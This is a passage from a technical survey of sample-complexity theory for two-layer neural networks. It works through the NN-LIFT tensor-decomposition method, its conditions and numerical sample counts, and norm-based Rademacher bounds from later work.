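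Finding the decomposition of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, but it is easy when the vectors are perpendicular. NN-LIFT makes them perpendicular by a step called whitening. It computes a d × k matrix W for which WᵀM₂W is the identity. The vectors v_j = √λ̃_j Wᵀw_j then satisfy Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ = WᵀM₂W, so they are k perpendicular unit vectors in k dimensions. Multiplying the tensor by W along each of its three sides turns it into

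Σ_j μ_j v_j ⊗ v_j ⊗ v_j, with μ_j = λ_j / λ̃_j^(3/2).

Power iteration then extracts the v_j one at a time. It starts from any vector u = Σ_j c_j v_j, multiplies the tensor by u along two sides, and rescales the result to length 1 to get the next u. Before rescaling, the new vector is Σ_j μ_j c_j² v_j, so the ratio between any two of the products μ_j c_j is squared at every step. If one product starts 10% larger than the others, it is about 200,000 times larger after seven steps, and u is almost exactly the corresponding v_j. The algorithm tries several starting vectors, keeps the best result, subtracts that component from the tensor, and repeats until it has all k. Reversing the whitening then gives the w_j.

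For Gaussian inputs the computer never has to store the d³ entries of the tensor. Multiplying it by u along two sides gives the average over the examples of

y [(u·x)² x − 2(u·x) u − |u|² x],

which takes about nd operations. These sums also split easily across processors. With enough of them, the running time is of the same order as that of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

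The tensor does not determine the sign of w_j, because changing the signs of both w_j and λ_j leaves it the same. NN-LIFT therefore requires an activation with σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), such as the step or the logistic sigmoid. In that case

a σ(w·x + b) = a − a σ(−w·x − b),

so a neuron with the wrong sign can still compute the right function once the output weight and the constant are adjusted. A ReLU does not have this property. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), reversing its sign leaves a linear function of x unaccounted for.

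### Biases and output weights

A neuron varies only along its own weight vector, so its Fourier transform is concentrated on the line through w_j. At a frequency on the line through w_l, therefore, only neuron l contributes. Changing the bias b_l shifts the neuron along this line, which changes the phase of its Fourier transform but not the magnitude. At a frequency of length 1/2 the phase changes by πb_l, so the learner can recover the bias if it lies between −1 and 1.

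To estimate the phase, NN-LIFT draws random frequencies ω from a small cap around w_l/2 on the sphere of radius 1/2, and averages

y e^(−2πi ω·x) / p(x)

over the examples. Dividing by p(x) turns the average over inputs into an integral over space, as the Fourier transform requires.

The output weights are the easiest parameters to estimate. Once the learner has estimates of every w_j and b_j, it can compute each neuron's output on each example and fit the labels by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This problem is convex and has an exact solution.

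### What Theorem 3 assumes

The guarantee for the whole procedure is Theorem 3 of the paper. Its conditions are:

- The learner knows p(x), at least up to a constant factor, and the boundary terms in the integration by parts vanish.
- The inputs lie in a ball of radius r, and the density there is at least some ψ > 0.
- The weight vectors have length 1 and are linearly independent.
- Every λ_j and every λ̃_j is non-zero.
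- The activation has limited slope and satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z).
- The biases lie between −1 and 1.
- The label noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.
- The outputs of the hidden neurons are not too close to linearly dependent, a condition for ridge regression called bounded statistical leverage.

With high probability, the learned network then has a squared error of order ε², up to logarithms, if n is at least

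(k/ε²) · E‖M₃(x) M₃(x)ᵀ‖ · poly(other quantities).

M₃(x) is the tensor S₃(x) written as a d × d² matrix, and the double bars stand for the largest singular value. The other quantities include the spread of the λ̃_j, 1/λ_min, the ratio s_max/s_min of the weight matrix, 1/ψ, the noise level and the sizes of the output weights.

Two of the conditions seem to conflict, since a density cannot both fade to zero at the boundary and stay above ψ. Janzamin and colleagues resolve this by using only the examples with p(x) ≥ ψ in the Fourier step. If some λ̃_j is zero, they suggest whitening instead with the tensor itself, multiplied along one side by a random vector θ, which replaces λ̃_j with λ_j (w_j·θ).

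The proof also requires every λ̃_j to be positive, because the definition of v_j contains √λ̃_j, but the theorem does not state this condition. If every λ̃_j is negative, we can change the sign of M₂. If the signs are mixed, M₂ has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and no real W turns it into the identity. For step neurons and Gaussian inputs, λ̃_j has the opposite sign to a_j b_j, so whitening fails for a network with two positive output weights and biases of 0.5 and −0.5. Using the random vector θ seldom fixes this, since for ten perpendicular weight vectors all the signs agree with probability only 1/512.

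This gap can be fixed. Multiplying the tensor along one side by each of two random vectors gives two matrices, M and M′. The w_j are then eigenvectors of M times the pseudo-inverse of M′, whatever the signs of the λ_j. The sample count would need to be recalculated, but the method would remain polynomial.

When the network has more neurons than inputs, the paper uses the sixth-order score function and treats the result as a third-order tensor in d² dimensions. This allows up to about d² neurons if the d²-dimensional vectors w_j ⊗ w_j are linearly independent. It also requires much more data, because the factor of d³ for Gaussian inputs, derived below, becomes d⁶, which is 10^12 at d = 100.

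### Where the sample count comes from

The bound is large mainly because of the sampling error in the tensor. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so S₃(x), which is roughly x ⊗ x ⊗ x, has size about d^(3/2), or 1,000 at d = 100. Averaging n examples reduces the error to about 1,000/√n, so an error of 0.1 requires 10^8 examples. The bound also includes the factor k because errors in all k neurons contribute to the network's error.

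Janzamin and colleagues compare their count with Barron's, which is about kd/ε². Take d = 100, k = 10 and a root-mean-square error of ε = 0.1, and leave out constants and logarithms:

| Sample count | Examples |
|---|---|
| Barron's best fit, kd/ε² | 10^5 |
| NN-LIFT, kd³/ε² | 10^9 |
| NN-LIFT with s_min = 0.1 and s_max near 1 | 10^15 |

Even when the neurons are well separated, the efficient algorithm needs 10,000 times as much data, or about a million examples for each of the network's 1,021 parameters.

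Part of this gap comes from the proof. The matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the sampling error, depends on the norm of the average of M₃M₃ᵀ. The paper replaces this with the average of the norm, which is larger. For a single Gaussian input x, M₃M₃ᵀ is large mainly in the direction of x. That direction varies between examples, so the average is spread evenly over all d directions and equals exactly (d + 1)(d + 2) times the identity matrix. Using the norm of the average would therefore reduce the factor d³ to about d², and the 10^9 examples to about 10^7.

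An error δ in a weight vector changes w·x by up to r|δ|, so the proof includes a factor of r² that is missing from the theorem's list. With r near √d, that factor would multiply the count by another 100. It is also avoidable, because for Gaussian inputs the root-mean-square change in w·x is only |δ|.

The conditioning matters more than either of these. The full sample count contains the factor s_max²/s_min⁶. The power is six because W can magnify errors by a factor of 1/s_min, the tensor is multiplied by W three times, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of the total magnification. If two neurons have weight vectors 8 degrees apart, s_min is 0.1 and 1/s_min⁶ is a million. Ten random directions in 100 dimensions do much better, with s_min about 0.68 and a total factor of about 17. But for 100 random directions in 100 dimensions, s_min is typically around 1/d, so 1/s_min⁶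 is around 10^12. A bound that appears to grow like d³ can therefore grow more like d⁹ as the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs.

The paper reports no measured sample counts to compare with these figures. Its only test is a two-dimensional toy problem with two classes of points and a network of two hidden neurons. Janzamin and colleagues fixed the second neuron's weights at random values and plotted the loss as the first neuron's weights varied. The usual squared loss had spurious local minima, one of which separated the classes badly, while the loss for the tensor decomposition had none. This illustrates why one might prefer the tensor decomposition.

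### Neurons that leave no trace

If λ_j is zero, neuron j contributes nothing to the tensor and NN-LIFT cannot recover it. For Gaussian inputs, z_j is normal with mean b_j and variance 1, so these coefficients are easy to calculate. The table gives the averages of σ″ and σ‴. Multiplying them by a_j gives λ̃_j and λ_j, respectively.

| Neuron | Bias | Average of σ″ | Average of σ‴ |
|---|---|---|---|
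| Step | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Step | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Step | 1 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

For a step neuron, the average of σ‴ is (b² − 1)φ(b), where φ is the standard normal density, so the method misses a neuron whose bias is exactly 1 or −1. It can detect a neuron with a bias close to these values but needs many samples, because the sample count grows as 1/λ_min². At b = 0.9 this factor is 62 times as large as at b = 0. Smooth activations also require many samples. For a logistic neuron with no bias and an output weight of at most 1, 1/λ² is at least 250, and the count of 10^9 does not include this factor.

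An exact bias of 1 is a coincidence, but a ReLU with no bias is one of the most studied neurons in later theory. It equals z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so its third derivative and all higher odd-order derivatives average zero under Gaussian inputs. A network made entirely of such neurons therefore produces a tensor of zeros. The even orders still carry information, and the fourth derivative, for example, averages −0.40. Zheng's algorithm for positive ReLU networks is based on higher even moments, and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) also works with Hermite tensors.

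### The floor on the density

Because of the Fourier step, the sample count also depends on the floor ψ, the integral ζ of f over the input space, and the area |Ω| of the cap that supplies the frequencies. All three can change exponentially with d, and Janzamin and colleagues do not work out their combined effect. A rough calculation is possible for Gaussian inputs with d = 100, if the Fourier step uses only the inputs within √d = 10 of the origin.

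The floor ψ is exponentially small here for any density, not only a Gaussian one, because no density can exceed 1/volume throughout the ball. The ball's volume is about 2.4 × 10^60, so ψ is at most about 4 × 10^(−61). When k is below d, the integral ζ is infinite over all space because f is constant in any direction perpendicular to every weight vector. It therefore makes sense only over the ball, where it is at most the volume. The proof's count for this step contains ζ/ψ, which is then around 10^120.

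The same count also contains |Ω|², which is tiny. In 100 dimensions, the whole sphere of radius 1/2 has an area of only 4 × 10^(−68), and the cap is a small part of it. The product of ζ/ψ and |Ω|² is below 10^(−14), so the formula requires less than one example.

This absurd answer arises because the proof assumes that the average used to estimate the phase has a mean proportional to 1/|Ω|, which follows from integrating over all space rather than over the ball. For a step neuron, this mean would be nearly 10^67 times |a_l|, but an integral over the ball cannot exceed the ball's volume, about 10^60.

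Calculating the mean directly on the ball gives a more sensible result. For a step neuron with a bias of 0.5, the mean is about 0.13|a_l| times the volume and the random error is about 2/√n times the volume, so the exponential factors cancel from their ratio. With |a_l| = 0.1, estimating the phase to within 0.1 radians takes on the order of a million examples.

The phase no longer gives the right bias, because restricting the integral to a ball blurs the neuron's Fourier transform. A bias of 0.5 comes out as about 0.43 however many examples we use. Doubling the radius cuts this error to a fifth, but takes about 10^35 times as many examples, because the density is so low in the outer part of the ball. For Gaussian inputs, the Fourier step is therefore slightly wrong unless we use a larger ball and exponentially more examples.

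The method does not depend on this step. Janzamin and colleagues describe an alternative that adds neurons one at a time, as Barron did, but takes the weight vectors from the tensor step. A grid search is then enough to find the remaining parameters, which are each neuron's bias and output weight.

### Knowing the input density

Janzamin and colleagues point out that the density is known when the learner designs the experiment, as in a drug trial or a survey. Nobody has a formula for the density of photographs or text, so the learner must estimate S₂ and S₃ from the inputs, though this requires no labels. Some families of distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, have efficient estimation methods.

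Without such a family, the estimation can be far harder than the original problem. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (Gao, Makkuva and colleagues, 2018) gives an estimator that assumes only that the density is smooth. It fits a polynomial to the logarithm of the density around each point and takes the derivatives from the fit. With cubic polynomials, the bound on the error in S₃ falls as n^(−1/(d+8)). At d = 100, halving the bound takes 2^108 times as many inputs, or about 3 × 10^32. Smoother densities allow polynomials of higher degree and a better rate. In experiments, the error fell faster than the bound, but the inputs had only two dimensions, too few to test the dependence on d.

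Later work has not removed the assumption that the density is known in general. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) still makes it, and Borsoi and colleagues describe the score function as very hard to estimate without further assumptions. They also report other uses of the moment approach, including learning ReLUs with biases under Gaussian inputs and finding starting points for gradient descent.

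Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs*, avoided score functions by assuming only that x and −x are equally likely. For a single ReLU without a bias, y = max(0, w·x), averaging over x and −x cancels the nonlinearity and gives

E[y x] = ½ E[x xᵀ] w.

Two ordinary averages and a matrix inverse therefore recover w. For a network with several outputs, their algorithm looks for combinations of the outputs that behave like a single neuron. Any such combination ŷ satisfies

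E[ŷ²] = 2 E[ŷ xᵀ] E[x xᵀ]^(−1) E[ŷ x],

and the algorithm finds the right combinations from averages of products of up to four inputs and outputs. It then solves the one-neuron problem for each. The number of examples is polynomial in d and 1/ε if the weight matrices and a third matrix, which depends on how often pairs of neurons have opposite signs, are well conditioned.

Symmetry is a much weaker requirement than a known density. A learner who can obtain new labels can make the data symmetric by adding −x for every x, which at most doubles the number of labels needed. But the method handles only ReLUs without biases and needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so a network with a single output, such as f, can have only one hidden neuron.

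## 2015: the same method when the target is not a network

Theorem 3 applies only if a two-layer network with k neurons generated the labels. Few real targets have exactly this form, so Janzamin and colleagues also prove Theorem 5, in which the target f can be any bounded function with a small enough Barron constant C_f. If several further conditions hold, NN-LIFT returns, with high probability, a network f̂ with

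E[(f(x) − f̂(x))²] ≤ O(r²C_f²) · (1/√k + δ₁)² + O(ε²).

The paper's claim to cover general targets rests on this theorem.

### The terms of the bound

The term O(ε²) is the estimation error, which shrinks with more data, as in Theorem 3. The other term is the approximation error, which comes from Barron's theorem for networks with bounded weights. Adding neurons reduces 1/√k but does not affect δ₁.

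This is because δ₁ is Barron's δ_τ, the distance between the activation σ and a step function, at steepness τ = 1. For the logistic sigmoid, δ₁ is 1/2. The gap between σ and the step approaches 1/2 near zero, and ignoring inputs within ξ of zero adds 2ξ to the distance but narrows the gap by at most ξ/4.

The bound is uninformative when the constant δ₁ is 1/2, because a predictor that always outputs f(0) has a better guarantee. On the ball, f(x) differs from f(0) by at most rC_f, so this predictor's root-mean-square error is at most rC_f. For a logistic network, Barron's version of the approximation bound is 2rC_f(1/√k + δ₁), which with this δ₁ is more than rC_f for every k.

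Janzamin and colleagues give two ways to reduce δ₁. One is to let the weight vectors have length τ > 1, which replaces δ₁ with δ_τ, a quantity that tends to zero as τ grows. But longer weight vectors make the neurons steeper, which magnifies any error in the estimated weights. The other is to use step neurons, for which δ₁ is zero and the approximation term is of order r²C_f²/k.

Step activations also violate an assumption of the theorem, which requires an activation with limited slope, because a step has a jump. The paper argues in a footnote that most inputs fall on the flat parts, where the slope is zero. But if the estimated weight vector of a step neuron with no bias is off by a small angle θ, the neuron gives the wrong output on a fraction θ/π of Gaussian inputs. The mean squared error is then θ/π, whereas for a smooth neuron it is of order θ². To reach a squared error of ε², the angle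 must be of order ε² instead of ε, so the number of examples grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², which is about 100 times as many for ε = 0.1.

### How the misfit enters the tensor

Barron's theorem provides a network f̃ close to f, and Theorem 3 shows that NN-LIFT can recover f̃ from labels generated by f̃. But the learner only has labels generated by f, so Theorem 5 does not follow from these two theorems alone.

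The difference f − f̃, the misfit, behaves differently from label noise. Noise averages to zero at every input, so its effect on the moment tensor disappears as the number of examples grows. The misfit is a fixed function of x, and its effect remains even with unlimited data:

E[f(x) S₃(x)] = E[f̃(x) S₃(x)] + E[(f(x) − f̃(x)) S₃(x)].

NN-LIFT needs the first tensor on the right, whose components are the weight vectors of f̃, but it can only estimate the sum.

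For example, suppose f is a network plus the term 0.1 · (u³ − 3u)/√6, where u is the coordinate of a standard Gaussian input along some direction. The extra term has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 and adds a component of size 0.1 · √6, or about 0.24, to the tensor in that direction. A step neuron with no bias and an output weight of 0.6 adds a component of the same size, so one cannot tell from the tensor alone which of the two is present.

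Barron's own risk bound does not have this problem. The network with the smallest training error is fitted directly to f, so its weights need not resemble those of any particular f̃. NN-LIFT has to recover particular weight vectors, so the proof has to show that the misfit barely changes them.

Janzamin and colleagues bound the disturbance with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

‖E[(f − f̃) S₃]‖ ≤ (root-mean-square misfit) × √E‖S₃‖².

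By Barron's theorem, the misfit is at most of order rC_f(1/√k + δ₁). For standard Gaussian inputs, the other factor is about d^1.5, which is 1,000 at d = 100.

The disturbance must stay below a threshold for the decomposition to work. Up to logarithms, the threshold is

λ_min · (λ̃_min/λ̃_max)^1.5 · s_min³/√k.

Here λ_min is the size of the weakest neuron's component in the tensor, and s_min is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. The whitening step is the reason s_min is cubed, and the factor 1/√k comes from power iteration in the k-dimensional whitened space. *Online and Differentially-Private Tensor Decomposition* (2016) also gives a tolerance of this form, the smallest coefficient divided by the square root of the dimension. It cites evidence that no method that subtracts components one at a time, as NN-LIFT does, can do better.

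### The conditions on C_f

Requiring the disturbance to be small enough gives upper limits on C_f. To shorten them, write B for 1/[r(1/√k + δ₁)], N₂ for √E‖S₂‖² and N₃ for √E‖S₃‖². Up to constants and logarithms, equation 60 of the paper requires C_f to be at most each of the following:

- **Accuracy:** (B/N₃) · λ_min · (λ̃_min/λ̃_max)² · (s_min³/s_max) · η, so that the errors in the weight vectors are at most about η.
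- **Threshold:** (B/N₃) · λ_min · (λ̃_min/λ̃_max)^1.5 · s_min³/√k, so that power iteration converges to the right vectors.
- **Whitening:** B · (N₃^(1/2)/N₂^(3/2)) · λ̃_min · s_min^1.5, so that errors in the whitening matrix have less effect than errors in the tensor.

For the Fourier step that estimates the biases, Equation 62 also requires C_f to be at most of order B · ψ · η₂, where ψ is the lower bound on the input density and η₂ is the error allowed in the Fourier average.

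A learner cannot check these limits in advance because quantities such as λ_min and s_min are properties of the approximating network f̃, which depends on the unknown target. The weight vectors of f̃ point along the random frequencies drawn in Barron's proof.

Theorem 5 also requires k such draws to be linearly independent. Janzamin and colleagues call this a mild condition, and for k ≤ d it holds with probability 1 if the frequencies are spread continuously over a region of the full d-dimensional space. But the condition rules out ridge functions, which are among the best cases for Barron's theorem, because all of a ridge function's frequencies lie on one line, so any two draws are parallel.

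The paper notes that the limit on C_f becomes stricter as k increases, even though more neurons improve the approximation. It attributes this to the tensor method having more weight vectors to recover. For logistic neurons, the factor B/√k in the threshold condition equals 1/[r(1 + δ₁√k)], which falls as k grows. For step neurons, this factor stays at 1/r, and the tightening comes from λ_min and s_min. With more neurons, each has a smaller share of the total output weight, and the weight vectors come closer to linear dependence.

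### Whether any target can meet the conditions

A smooth target, meaning one with a small C_f, does not guarantee that the conditions hold, because λ_min shrinks along with C_f. The coefficient λ_j is a_j times the average of σ‴, and Janzamin and colleagues take the output weights of f̃ to be at most 2C_f in size. Their paper does not include this scaling comparison.

Take standard Gaussian inputs, step neurons and k ≤ d. The average of σ‴ is then at most 0.40 in size, so λ_min ≤ 0.8C_f. Both λ̃_min/λ̃_max and s_min³/s_max are at most 1, δ₁ is zero, r is about √d, and N₃ is about d^1.5. The accuracy condition becomes

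C_f ≤ constant · √(k/d) · d^(−1.5) · 0.8C_f · η.

C_f cancels. Since √(k/d) is at most 1, what remains is

d^1.5 ≤ constant · η,

up to logarithms. But η is the error in a vector of length 1, so it must be well below 1 to be useful. The threshold condition similarly reduces to d² ≤ constant. The printed conditions therefore exclude this case, apart from very small d, however smooth the target is.

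With d = 100 and k = 10, the proof bounds the misfit by rC_f/√k, or about 3.2C_f, and the disturbance by about 3,200C_f. The threshold is at most 0.05C_f, even with perpendicular weight vectors and equal λ̃_j, so the disturbance bound is more than 60,000 times too large.

Much of that factor comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. The tensor S₃(x) is large mainly in the direction of x, which varies between examples. In any fixed direction it is only u³ − 3u, whose root-mean-square size is √6. For Gaussian inputs, a bound that Zheng uses limits the disturbance to √6 times the misfit, whatever the dimension. At d = 100 this lowers the bound on the disturbance to about 8C_f, still about 160 times the threshold.

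The rest of the gap arises because the misfit allowed by Barron's theorem can exceed the smallest output weight. The theorem keeps the total size of the output weights at or below 2rC_f, so the smallest is at most 2rC_f/k. It bounds the misfit only by rC_f/√k, which is larger once k exceeds 4. At k = 100, the misfit could be five times the weakest neuron's output weight. The theorem therefore cannot ensure that every neuron of f̃ leaves a recognisable component in the tensor.

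The same argument works for other input densities. Integration by parts shows that the average of σ‴ for a neuron equals the average of σ times the component of S₃ along its weight vector. Since σ is at most 1, λ_min is at most N₃ times the smallest output weight. N₃ then cancels from the threshold condition, and with the constants in the proof the condition becomes k ≤ √(ln k)/4, which no k satisfies.

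A better approximation theorem would not remove the problem for every f with a given C_f. Barron reports that the squared error of the best network cannot fall faster than k^(−1−2/d) in the worst case. In high dimensions, the worst-case root-mean-square misfit can therefore fall only slightly faster than 1/√k, while the average output weight falls as 1/k.

The Fourier condition has a similar problem. The proof bounds the misfit's effect on the Fourier average by the misfit divided by ψ, and ψ can be at most 1 divided by the volume of the ball. In the example with d = 100 and k = 10, this bound is at least 3.2C_f times the volume. The signal from a step neuron with a bias of 0.5 is only about 0.13|a_l| times the volume, which is at most 0.26C_f times the volume. A grid search for the biases would avoid this condition but not the tensor conditions.

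### Mixtures of Gaussian kernels

Corollary 1 is the paper's example of targets that meet the conditions. These are mixtures of Gaussian bumps,

f(x) = ∫ K(α(x + β)) G(dα, dβ), with K(x) = e^(−|x|²/2),

where β sets the position of each bump, 1/α is its width, and G gives the weights. Barron's rules for scaling and adding functions give C_f ≤ √d ∫ |α| |G|(dα, dβ). For step neurons and Gaussian inputs with standard deviation σ_x in each coordinate, the corollary requires

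∫ |α| |G|(dα, dβ) ≤ poly(1/d, 1/k, ε, 1/σ_x, e^(−1/σ_x²)).

Wide bumps have small α, so they satisfy this limit more easily. It is loosest for intermediate σ_x. If σ_x is very small, the inputs are so close to the origin that they rarely reach the thresholds of neurons with sizeable biases. If σ_x is very large, the radius r is large too.

The printed condition omits two factors that appear in its proof, the smallest output weight and the smallest bias of the approximating network. Without them, any mixture seems to satisfy the condition once we scale it down enough, because dividing G by 10 makes the left side ten times smaller and leaves the right side unchanged. Dividing G by 10 also makes the network's output weights ten times smaller, so restoring the output weight factor makes C_f cancel as before. With Barron's limit on the total output weight, C_f cancels for every σ_x.

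Even without these conditions, the risk bound would guarantee little for a single wide bump. Let f(x) = e^(−0.005|x|²), which has α = 0.1, with standard Gaussian inputs and d = 100. Its C_f is about 1 and r is about 10, so the approximation term r²C_f²/k is about 10 for ten neurons. Always predicting f(0) = 1 gives a squared risk of 0.16, and always predicting the average value, 0.61, gives 0.0018. The approximation term falls to 0.0018 only with about 55,000 neurons.

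### What the algorithm may still do

NN-LIFT may still work when the target is not a network, because the proof uses the largest misfit that Barron's theorem allows, and a particular target may be much closer to a network than that. Suppose that f is nearly a sum of ten step neurons in 100 dimensions, with perpendicular weight vectors, output weights of 1 and biases of 0.5. The tensor step then tolerates a root-mean-square misfit of up to about 0.006 with Zheng's bound on the disturbance, or about 0.00002 with the paper's factor of d^1.5. The network's output has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so f must match the network almost perfectly in either case.

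Little theory describes what such methods return when the misfit is larger. According to *Hierarchical Methods of Moments* (2018), analyses of existing methods assume that the data come from the model class and that its rank is known, and nothing explains the methods' output when these assumptions fail. *Spectral M-estimation with Applications to Hidden Markov Models* (2016) describes these methods as extremely sensitive to a wrong model. It cites Kulesza and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that simple versions can have arbitrarily large prediction errors when the chosen rank is too low.

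NN-LIFT has some protection against such errors because its last step is a regression on the actual labels. The regression can give zero weight to all the neurons from the earlier steps and keep only the constant c, so with enough data and a small enough penalty, the result predicts about as well as the best constant predictor or better. The spurious direction in the earlier example may be useful, since f varies along it.

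Zheng's 2026 algorithm for ReLU networks with positive output weights does not need to recover every neuron. It looks only for neurons whose weight exceeds about √k times the misfit, up to logarithmic factors, and its risk bound accounts for the ones it misses.

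## 2015 to 2026: bounds based on weight size, and how bounds compare with trained networks

Barron's risk bound contains the estimation term (kd/n) log n, where k is the number of neurons, d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples. For a network with 10,000 neurons and the MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, kd/n is about 131. Squared error is at most 1 when labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Yet *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) reports that a network of this size, trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, classified 98.8% of test images correctly.

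This network has 7.85 million weights, about 130 for every training image. No bound that grows with the number of weights can explain its accuracy. Bartlett's 1998 theorem had already given a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of the number of neurons, and since 2015 a simpler tool, Rademacher complexity, has given sharper bounds of this kind.

### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Give each training input x_i a random sign ξ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class F is

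Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i ξ_i f(x_i) ],

where the expectation is over the signs. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1.

This controls the quantity Δ from the chain of inequalities for the excess risk, the largest difference between risk and training error over the whole class. Imagine a second sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples at random doesn't change the distribution of the difference between their averages, and each swap amounts to a random sign. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in a class with values between −B and B has a sample average within

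2 E[Rad(F)] + B √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

of its true mean. We apply this to the losses of the networks. A limit of this kind, which holds for all members of a class at once, is called uniform convergence.

### A bound without the number of neurons

Consider ReLU networks on inputs in the cube [−1, 1]^d. An extra input fixed at 1 can play the role of the offsets. The path norm of a network is

Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖₁,

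where ‖w_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of neuron j's weights. E and colleagues derive the complexity of all networks with path norm at most Q in four steps:

1. Since max(0, tz) = t max(0, z) for positive t, we can rescale every w_j to have ‖w_j‖₁ = 1 and adjust a_j to compensate. The path norm is then the sum of the |a_j|.
2. The network's correlation with the signs is the sum of its neurons' correlations, weighted by the a_j. This is at most Q times the largest correlation that any single neuron can reach, so k drops out.
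3. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so we can replace it with a linear function without lowering the complexity. Allowing for negative correlations costs a factor of 2.
4. A linear function u·x with ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1 correlates best with the signs when it uses one coordinate. There are d coordinates, each with two possible signs, and the largest of these 2d random averages is at most √(2 ln(2d)/n) in expectation.

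Together these give

Rad ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

For MNIST the right-hand side is 0.031Q, whether the network has ten neurons or ten million.

The result is a special case of a theorem by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. They measure each neuron's incoming weights with a p-norm, (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p), and combine the neurons with a q-norm. The bound does not depend on width when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, which includes ordinary weight decay (p = q = 2). When the sum is below 1, sufficiently wide networks with three or more layers can fit any labels with arbitrarily small norms, so limiting the norm gives no guarantee on the risk.

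The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues doubles with each extra layer. Golowich and colleagues removed the dependence on depth in 2018, under further conditions on the weights. Pan and Zhang (2022) outline the argument in *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks*. In a deep enough network that meets these conditions, at least one early layer is nearly of rank one, so it passes on essentially a single number. The remaining layers then compute a function of one variable, and the complexity of such functions doesn't grow with depth. A two-layer network has only one doubling, so removing the dependence on depth improves its bound little.

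### A bound in terms of the target

The path norm of a trained network is known only after training. E and colleagues therefore proved a bound that depends on the target instead. They write the target as an average over infinitely many ReLU neurons,

f(x) = ∫ a(w) σ(w·x) dπ(w),

where π is a probability distribution over weight vectors with ‖w‖₁ = 1. Many choices of a and π can represent the same function. The norm γ(f) is the smallest root-mean-square value of a(w) among them:

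γ(f) = inf √(∫ a(w)² dπ(w)).

If f is itself a network with path norm Q, then γ(f) is at most Q, because we can give each neuron a probability proportional to |a_j| ‖w_j‖₁. γ(f) is also finite for any target for which ∫ ‖ω‖₁² |f̂(ω)| dω is finite. This integral resembles the Barron constant but squares the frequency norm, and it can still grow with the dimension d. For the Gaussian kernel e^(−|x|²/2) at d = 100, it is about 6,400, while Barron's 1994 constant is about 80.

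The approximation term comes from Barron's sampling argument. Averaging k neurons drawn from π gives an expected squared error of at most γ²/k and an expected path norm of at most γ. By Markov's inequality, the error is below 3γ²/k with probability at least 2/3, and the path norm is below 2γ with probability at least 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so for every width k some draw satisfies both bounds, and the path norm bound does not grow with k.

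To find a network with small weights, E and colleagues minimise a penalised training error,

J(θ) = (1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i; θ))² + λ (path norm of θ + 1), with λ ≥ 4√(2 ln(2d)/n).

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the network's output is clipped to the range [0, 1], which contains the target's values. For labels without noise, the minimiser f̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] ≤ constant × { γ²/k + λγ + [γ + √ln(n/δ)]/√n }.

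If γ is below 1, it counts as 1 in every term except γ²/k.

The smallest allowed λ equals the rate at which the uniform convergence bound grows with the path norm, so the penalty is at least as large as most of the possible gap between risk and training error. The minimiser's J is no larger than the sampled network's, so the minimiser's risk is also small.

No term in the bound grows with k, so adding neurons does not worsen it. Once k reaches γ√n, the bound is of order γ√((ln d)/n), up to a logarithm of n. Barron's best bound was of order C_f √((d/n) log n), so √(ln d) has replaced the explicit factor of √d. For noisy labels with light tails, E and colleagues cap the loss, and their bound gains further logarithmic factors.

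The constants are again large. With γ = 1, d = 100, δ = 0.01 and a very wide network, the constants in the proof give a bound on the squared error of about 0.29 for a million examples, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by always predicting 1/2. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.03.

In *The Efficacy of L1 Regularization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Gu and Ding (2020) proved a similar result for sigmoidal networks trained on absolute error. If the output weights' absolute values sum to at most V, the excess absolute error of a wide enough network is of order V√((d log n)/n). Li and colleagues contrast this with Barron's root-mean-square error, which falls only as (d/n)^(1/4). But with noisy labels, much of the gain comes from the choice of loss. If the noise has a smooth density, a prediction off by a small amount e raises the expected absolute error only in proportion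 to e². An excess absolute error of order √(d/n) then allows a squared error of the same order, which is Barron's rate.

### Learning one neuron in rising dimension

E and colleagues compared networks with kernel ridge regression, a classical method with a convex training problem. Their kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network whose first-layer weights come from a fixed distribution π₀, so training adjusts only the output weights. The error bound for kernel ridge regression depends on n in the same way as the network bound, but uses a norm of the target tied to π₀ in place of γ. When the target is a single neuron, γ is 1, but the kernel's norm is infinite if π₀ is spread evenly over all directions, because an average spread over all directions can't put all its weight on one.

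E and colleagues used one ReLU neuron as the target in their experiment and estimated the exponent β, where the risk falls as n^(−β). The last two columns give the factor by which n must grow to halve the risk, calculated from β.

| Input dimension | β, network | β, kernel | Factor, network | Factor, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 2.0 | about 140 |

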